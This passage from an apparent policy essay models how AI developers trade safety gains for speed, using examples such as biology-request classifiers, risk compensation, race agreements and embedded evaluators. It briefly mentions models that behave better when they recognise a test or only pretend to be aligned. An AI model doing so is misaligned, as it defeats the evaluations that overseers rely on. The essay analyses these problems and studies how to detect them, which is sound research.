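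In the first section's invented example, a month's delay cost $1.3 billion, and testing had to cut the probability of failure by 1.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. If automation shortened the same tests to a week, the delay would cost about $0.3 billion, and testing would need to cut the probability of failure by only about 0.3 points. A developer would then run some tests it would otherwise skip.

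This assumes that the faster tests find the same faults as slower ones, even in a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects outside evaluators to be able to notice when an evaluation has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. Noticing such failures takes experience, and probably more time than running a standard set of tests.

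### Holding back only the dangerous part

A developer can release a model for most purposes before every use is safe, and pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, using a classifier to detect them and send them to a less capable model. Anthropic says that waiting until it had made much more progress on safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months".

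The company then spent several weeks making the classifier more precise. It rewrote the rules that separate harmless questions from dangerous ones, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that this had cut biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms or test results. It still didn't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't use it for much of their work.

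This approach can make a long wait affordable. Xoomar's *95% of Claude Fable 5 Sessions Put AI Safety on Trial*, a blog post about the launch, reports that at least 95 percent of early sessions never switched to a weaker model. If the blocked requests accounted for 5 percent of what a developer could lose, then in the earlier example, holding them back for a month would cost $65 million instead of $1.3 billion. Reducing the risk by 0.065 points would then justify the wait. The real cost may be higher, because a drug company that can't use a model for its main work might take all its business elsewhere.

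Anthropic treats different dangers differently. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the rules for Opus 5.5.

| Type of request | Response |
|---|---|
| Offensive hacking, such as writing code that exploits a flaw | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with both harmless and dangerous uses | Opus 5 answers |
| Some specialised work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers |
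| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |

The last two safeguards also protect Anthropic's lead, since they make it harder for competitors to use Opus 5.5 to build or train a rival model. A developer has a commercial reason to adopt safeguards like these even if it cares little about safety.

Anthropic also had to choose between releasing quickly and being open with customers. It initially hid one of its safeguards from users. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company saying that invisible safeguards could be narrower, "allowing us to ship quickly with very few false positives". After complaints, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. Users can get around a visible safeguard more easily, so the company had to make it broader. It warned that more legitimate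 machine-learning work would trigger the safeguard as a result.

Sending risky requests to a weaker model does little to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes during an ordinary task, and nothing to prevent accidents during testing.

### When developers spend the gain on speed

The biology classifier made Fable 5 safer, but it also let Anthropic release the model weeks or months earlier. Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, who concluded that American drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. The essay also suggests that RLHF may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models.

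Its simplest model has one developer and no competitors. The developer chooses how capable a system to deploy, and its expected payoff is

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Here C is capability, measured by its value to the developer, and S is the amount of safety work. The first factor is the chance of avoiding a disaster. The constant k is what the developer would keep without the new system but lose in a disaster, much like the stake in Gan's model. The developer does best by choosing C = S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is below k.

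If k is zero, the developer doubles capability whenever safety work doubles, so the chance of avoiding a disaster stays at 37 percent. If k is positive, more safety work can make a disaster more likely, because it can lead a developer that would have deployed nothing to take a risk. The table shows this for k = 1, with and without an upper limit on capability.

| Safety work | Chance of avoiding a disaster, no limit on capability | Same, if capability can't exceed 3 |
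|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 39% | 83% |

Once the developer reaches the limit, it can't use extra safety work to go further, so that work lowers the risk. The essay compares this to flying. Hardly anyone would board a plane as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so early improvements led to more crashes by making people willing to fly. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines gain little by flying recklessly.

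A developer that overestimates its safety work takes more risk. If k is zero and the developer believes it has done twice as much safety work as it has, the chance of avoiding a disaster falls from 37 to 14 percent.

Competition gives developers another reason to trade safety gains for better performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which developers choose between safer systems and better-performing ones. If they all learn of a discovery that makes safety easier to achieve, each could keep its performance the same and lower its risk, or accept more risk in return for better performance. A developer that chooses lower risk may fall behind rivals that choose performance. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of the model, this competition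 can erase the benefit of the discovery. It can also raise the total risk, but only under quite restrictive assumptions.

Developers offset less of the benefit of safety research when they are already close to the best performance they can achieve at a reasonable cost. Safety research may help most with the least cautious developers, because they have little room left to take more risk. Among more careful developers, small improvements may not reduce risk, but a large enough improvement takes them to the performance limit and then lowers the risk. The model does not account for the possibility that safety research also raises that limit, as it might if developers used more reliable AI systems to do research.

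Gan's calculations suggest that developers would offset part of the gain from more productive safety research by speeding up. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive in the main scenario and nobody changes speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. When each developer responds by raising its research share from 50 to 61 percent of compute, the probability falls only to 66 percent. The table gives Gan's results for other levels of productivity.

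| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe risk if developers keep using 50% of compute | Share they choose | Risk at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Main scenario | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Developers lose 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain by speeding up. When productivity doubles, they reach the maximum share Gan allows and can't offset any further improvement.

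Better safety research can also slow developers down, as the first row shows. When safety research is 25 percent less productive than in the main scenario, waiting another month achieves so little that developers go as fast as possible. Raising productivity to the main scenario's level makes waiting worthwhile, and they cut their research share from 95 to 50 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 89 to 75 percent, compared with 81 percent if they had stayed at full speed. In terms of the first section's inequality, safety research encourages waiting if it increases Δp, but discourages waiting if it removes so much of the danger in advance that little remains to fix in another month.

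Better techniques would reduce risk less if developers followed a common rule on speed. Under Gan's rule, the probability of catastrophe is already about 6 percent, and making safety research 25 percent more productive lowers it by only one percentage point. Here too, developers use part of the gain to move faster, because the share of compute that is best for them jointly rises from 0.06 to 0.22 percent.

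Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* also distinguishes between developing better safety techniques and increasing the safety budget, which is how much usefulness a developer will give up for safety. Techniques that sacrifice less usefulness help a developer that wants to be careful but is in a hurry. A developer that mainly wants to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff may instead choose whatever looks reassuring, even if another technique would reduce the risk more for the same loss of usefulness. The essay therefore favours techniques that outsiders can check.

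### Letting rivals check one another

Checks also matter for agreements on speed, because a rival may be racing in secret. Fudenberg and Koh study this in a version of their model where each firm deploys a new capability only after a fixed lag, and its rival can't see the capability until then. Two firms agree to advance at the speed of safety research, and each will race forever if it discovers that the other has broken the agreement. A firm that cheats can race undetected for the length of the lag. Its rival then starts racing too, but can't develop faster than the cheater, so the cheater keeps its lead permanently. A longer lag gives the cheater a larger lead, which makes cheating more attractive.

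The earlier example had α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which put the cutoffs for the hazard at 0.5 and 1. With a constant hazard of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 0.40 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.34 if the rival notices immediately, but almost 0.42 if the rival takes a very long time to notice. The two options are equal at a lag of 0.61 (in arbitrary units of time), and the firms can't sustain the agreement if the lag is longer. With a hazard of 0.6, the longest workable lag is 0.09.

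The lag matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain the slower pace even with an extremely short lag, and above 1, they can sustain it however long the lag is. Racing remains a possible outcome at every lag, so openness can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The result depends on several simplifying assumptions. There are only two firms, they start level, and both know the lag and the danger. An unreleased capability is also assumed to bring in no profit and cause no harm. In reality, a developer can use an unreleased model for research, which makes secret progress more attractive, but the model can also cause accidents, which makes secret progress less attractive.

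Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, could shorten the lag by reporting on its internal progress. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents. It can demand that METR remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

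Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work, although the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

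OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors in October. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

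An evaluator shortens the lag only if rivals learn what it finds. METR's November estimate of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic is the kind of information they would need. Developers can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But those models were already on sale, so the tests didn't reveal what either company was developing.

A limit on research speed would also require monitoring compute. Counting a developer's chips isn't enough, because the same chips can be used to serve customers, train a stronger model or do safety research. Inspectors would need records of how the developer used the chips. Anthropic considers information about its compute and training commercially sensitive, according to Infobae. An embedded evaluator might protect such information by confirming that a developer had stayed within an agreed limit without publishing the figures.

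Today anyone can test how a released model behaves, including how often it refuses harmless requests. But rivals can't reliably check how much compute a developer uses for capability research, how capable its best internal model is, or when it started training the next one.
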